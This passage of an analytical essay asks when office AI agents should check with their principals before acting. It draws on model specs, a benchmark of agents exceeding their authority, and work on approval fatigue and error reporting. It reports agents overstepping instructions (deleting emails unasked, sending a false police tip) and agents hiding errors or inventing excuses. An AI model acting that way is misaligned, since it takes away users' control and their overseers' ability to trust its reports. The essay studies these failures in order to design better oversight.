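| A colleague who uses the same agent | 5 minutes | 0.3 minutes | Act |
| A regular supplier | 1 hour | 1.4 minutes | Ask |
| A new client | 20 hours | 24.2 minutes | Ask |

A longer relationship can reduce the social harm from an agent's action, but it can also increase it. A client of ten years may readily forgive a wrong attachment because the firm has done so much good work for them. But an old friend is likely to be more hurt than an acquaintance to learn that an agent wrote a condolence message.

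An agent often can't know what social harm an action would do, because much of what determines it was never written down. A manager may remember that a client's finance director took offence at a meeting in the spring, but no email mentions it. In other cases the agent knows the relevant fact but has to recognise that it is private. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes an example from OpenAI's latest guidance in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants, and the model must not mention a pregnancy that the user confided in another conversation. An email that gave the pregnancy as the reason could do lasting harm even if it was accurate and well written.

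The agent can apply the rule with a rough estimate of the social damage. If it thinks a mistake has a 95% chance of doing none and a 5% chance of doing 20 hours' worth, the average is 60 minutes. The expected loss is then 0.02 × 70 = 1.4 minutes, which is enough to justify asking.

An agent's errors in p are harder to correct for when it misjudges S for the same reason. An agent that doesn't recognise a note as confidential will also see little chance that sending it is a mistake. The principal can avoid relying on the agent's estimate by settling some cases in advance, for example by requiring it to ask before it writes to any client.

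### Four questions about an action

For cases that no standing instruction covers, four questions help to estimate the social cost:

1. Who will see the action before anyone could undo it? If nobody will, the social cost is close to zero.
2. In whose name is the agent acting? People will blame that person or organisation for a mistake, especially if they don't know an agent was involved.
3. What will people take the action to show? A wrong date suggests carelessness, while a removal or a refusal can look like a judgement of someone.
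4. If it goes wrong, would people believe the explanation, and would it help? An explanation can correct a false impression but can't remove a true one.

Suppose the manager's agent is about to decline a colleague's leaving party because the calendar shows another meeting. The colleague will see the reply within minutes, under the manager's name, and may conclude that the manager doesn't care that she is leaving. If told that software had declined, she would probably believe it, but she might still mind that the manager hadn't looked at the invitation. The agent should ask first, even though the manager could reverse the reply with one click. It can decline a mass invitation to a sales webinar without asking, because the organiser will draw no conclusion from the reply.

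The questions draw on the research about belief and trust, but nobody has tested whether agents that use them make better decisions. An agent can also answer them wrongly, especially the third, which requires knowing something about the people involved.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), under the Spec, models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, consider the circumstances of those affected, and follow relevant social and professional norms. They should also be truthful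 about what they do and what they are unsure of, which would apply to admitting a mistake.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the revision moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level, which users can't override, to user level, which they can. That gives the principal more control, but the side effects often fall on other people. Mowshowitz regrets the change but notes an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference. Root-level rules still emphasise the exposure of private personal information.

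Another root-level rule requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. The false tip that another company's model sent to the Philadelphia police while carrying out invented tasks shows why such a rule is useful.

The Spec comes closest to addressing social damage when it discusses a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may point out that possibility and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its own prediction of regret as the user's decision. Such an email can reach the right person and be worded exactly as the user intended, in which case the only damage is to the relationship. The previous version of the Spec (OpenAI (2025)) also covered harm to reputation, and its examples of errors included sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a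 person that then spreads on social media.

In January 2026, Anthropic published its constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it intends for the model. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026), a critical essay by Microsoft's AI chief, quotes Anthropic's statement that the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* cites the constitution's instruction to avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions. The constitution also advises that pausing for human confirmation is generally most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action, which is close to the rule above. It includes honesty about one's own mistakes among the standards of a good professional.

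Microsoft's draft code is less settled. The company released the 37-page document on 14 September 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, and the company was not yet using it in training (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). Under the draft, a model must show "durable operations" to someone before running them and stop at an agreed point unless somebody renews its authorisation. It must not hide information from human auditors, and it must fail at a task if success would meaningfully violate the code.

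These provisions therefore cover social damage only in general terms, through words such as "norms", "those affected" and "irreversible". None mentions that people may still distrust a model or its principal after a successful undo. The wording also allows a narrow technical reading. If one looks only at the calendar, removing a guest from an event is neither irreversible nor durable.

### How often agents overstep, and whether asking helps

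The best measurements of agents exceeding their authority come from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, an October 2026 paper by researchers at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina. They expanded 44 documented cases into 286 tasks, each with an instruction, completion criteria and a list of actions that went beyond the instruction. The test environment left those actions technically possible, because an agent that can delete files may not have permission to. A simulated principal answered questions but never volunteered the limits.

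The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three software frameworks, which gave 24 combinations. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs overall, but the rate ranged from 10.5% for one combination using GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one using GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort).

The overall figure doesn't apply to ordinary office use, and it could be too low even for these tasks, because the count excluded unauthorised actions that weren't on the list. A human reviewer agreed with the automated verdict on whether the agent had overstepped in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

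Many of the unauthorised actions did no conventional harm. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action directly harmed safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper argues that overstepping damages the relationship between user and agent even when nothing else goes wrong. In its example, Emily asks an agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some itself. Emily finds that she has lost only promotions, but she trusts the agent less. Her reaction is plausible, and resembles that of the investor who disconnected her email after an unauthorised but innocuous message. But the benchmark didn't measure how users felt.

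Agents consulted the simulated principal before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped less often in those runs, and the odds were 40% lower after adjustment for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task. This is the only direct evidence here in favour of asking first, but asking may not be what made the difference, because an agent that notices a limit may be more likely both to ask about it and to respect it. Agents also still overstepped in about one in seven of the runs in which they consulted the principal.

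### The approve button nobody reads

If an agent asks too often, people may start approving its requests without reading them. AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026), a post on a design agency's blog, argues that reviewers who must approve every action wear out within an hour. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, gives some evidence of a similar problem in medicine, where clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the safety alerts in prescribing software. But many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct. Dismissing a warning also isn't quite the same as approving a request.

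The basic rule assumes that the principal catches every mistake the agent asks about. If the principal catches only a fraction c of them, the agent should ask when c × p × (T + S) > q. Each unnecessary question can also lower c for the next one, so the agent has to consider its questions together rather than one at a time.

Suppose two of an agent's 100 actions in a day are client emails like the one above, and the other 98 are routine filing. If it never asks, the expected loss from mistakes is 2 × 24.2 + 98 × 0.2 = 68 minutes. Assume a principal who reads a request properly takes a minute and catches 90% of mistakes, while one who skims takes six seconds and catches 30%.

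| Policy | Minutes spent answering | Expected cost of remaining mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| Ask about everything, with careful reading | 100 | 6.8 | 106.8 |
| Ask about everything, with skimming | 10 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| Ask only about the two emails, with careful reading | 2 | 24.4 | 26.4 |

On these invented figures, carefully approving every action is worse than never being asked, and skimming is only slightly better. So the objection is right about constant questions, but it supports asking selectively. Technical labels alone may not make an agent selective enough. In the replay study, a guard with finer classes still requested approval about 1.6 times per run.

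AI Guild Blue recommends sorting actions by reversibility and stakes, so that only irreversible, high-stakes actions need a person's immediate judgement. The agent can handle other actions with an undo, a fixed rule or a summary for the person to read later. This would save the person's attention, but the sorting must account for social effects, or the agent will treat declining a party invitation as safe because it can accept later.

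Principals can also replace some questions with limits set beforehand. Yang and colleagues' TaskVM prototype lets the user mark facts that must stay the same while the agent works. For example, someone who postpones a briefing by a day can protect a paid flight booking, and a separate program then checks that the booking hasn't changed. The design firm's manager could similarly protect every file that a colleague had edited that day.

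### Cautious agents and unpredictable people

The benchmark provides some evidence against a second objection, that an agent which keeps stopping to ask will get little done. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the principal most often, in 45.6% of runs, and completed about 95% of its tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash consulted least often, in 8.3% of runs, and completed 83.1%. Asking may not explain the difference, since these are different models, but Claude Sonnet 5 clearly could ask often and still complete most of its tasks.

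The simulated principal was always available, but a real one may be asleep. If waiting until morning carries a 10% chance of losing an order worth five hours of the manager's time, the expected loss from the delay is 30 minutes. That brings the expected loss from asking to 31 minutes, more than the 24.2 minutes at stake in the client email, so under the rule the agent should send it. It should first look for a less risky alternative, such as a short reply that promises an answer in the morning. In many other cases, it can leave the message as a draft and continue with the rest of the task.

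OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, written before the October revision, similarly expects agents to fill in details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. An assistant should choose the font for a private note without asking.

A third objection is that people's reactions vary too much for anyone to estimate social harm. One client would end the contract over the note about late payment, and another would apologise for paying late. But the agent only has to estimate an average, and a small chance of a severe reaction can be enough to justify asking first. Some reactions are also fairly predictable. Most people dislike receiving an unflattering private assessment of themselves, even if nobody can predict how much a given person will mind.

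The objection is stronger when the principal knows no more than the agent. If the agent wants to write to a stranger, the manager may have no idea how the stranger will react, and asking would do little except make the manager responsible for the choice. In the formula, c is close to zero. Writing politely and clearly labelling the message as coming from an agent would do more good than asking. The manager may still want to be asked whether the agent should write to strangers at all, since that decision doesn't require predicting anyone's reaction.

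### Reporting a mistake

An agent that discovers it has made a mistake should stop the task that caused it and tell its principal at once. If it has only a few seconds to undo the mistake, as when an email hasn't left yet, it should undo first and report immediately afterwards. Otherwise it should report first, because the principal may know something that affects the undo, such as that a colleague is already rewriting a missing draft. It should also keep a copy of anything it sent by mistake, so that a later undo doesn't destroy the only record.

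Agents don't always report their errors. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six new incidents in September, and that its AI systems hid errors. Late notice does harm, which is a strong argument for telling the principal at once, but the experimental support is indirect because no experiment has varied how quickly an office agent tells its principal about a mistake. In related experiments, users trusted a chatbot more when it corrected its own false claim than when another source did, and puzzle-solvers trusted a robot more when it acknowledged an error.

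The report should separate what the agent restored from what people saw. For the design firm, it might contain these entries (the times are invented).

| | State of the system | What people saw or did | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft | Deleted at 4:00 and restored at 5:02 from a snapshot taken at 3:50 | The colleague opened the folder at 4:08 | Whether she edited the draft between 3:50 and 4:00 |
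| The note | Sent at 4:00 and recalled at 5:03, with a copy kept for the manager | The client opened it at 4:20 | Whether the client forwarded it |

The manager can see from the table that the colleague needs to check her last ten minutes of work and that the recall came too late. This separation is supported only by argument, since nobody has tested whether principals who receive such a report repair relationships better.

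The agent should also distinguish recorded facts from its guesses about the cause. Brinsa's *Confession Is Not a Bug Fix* points out that a convincing apology can't establish what failed or whether the correction works, and the confession from Summer Yue's agent is an example. Yang and colleagues don't let an agent certify that it has completed a task, and an agent shouldn't certify that it has restored a folder either.

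The principal should then decide who contacts the affected people, and how. A message from the agent would be another action in the principal's name and could make things worse, as when the Muse agent apologised to a buyer with an invented excuse. The manager also knows whether the client would prefer a phone call, and has the standing to accept blame. Some indirect evidence supports this step. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false information, and many people in a study of chatbot apologies held the humans behind the chatbot responsible. Neither finding compares a principal's message with an agent's after the same mistake, so the case for leaving the decision to the principal rests mostly on responsibility.

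Urgent cases should be an exception to asking first. If an agent has mistakenly told a family to drive across town and can't reach its principal, waiting for permission would waste the family's evening. The principal can authorise the agent in advance to send a short warning that identifies the sender as software, tells the family not to set out and promises that the principal will get in touch. The agent shouldn't apologise on the principal's behalf or offer a reason that nobody has checked.

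A principal may also decide to tell nobody. The agent can point out who is likely to find out and what they might lose by not knowing, but in an ordinary case such as the deleted draft, it shouldn't overrule the principal by writing to those people itself. If the colleague asks the agent directly whether it deleted her file, it shouldn't deny it, but it can refer her to the manager.
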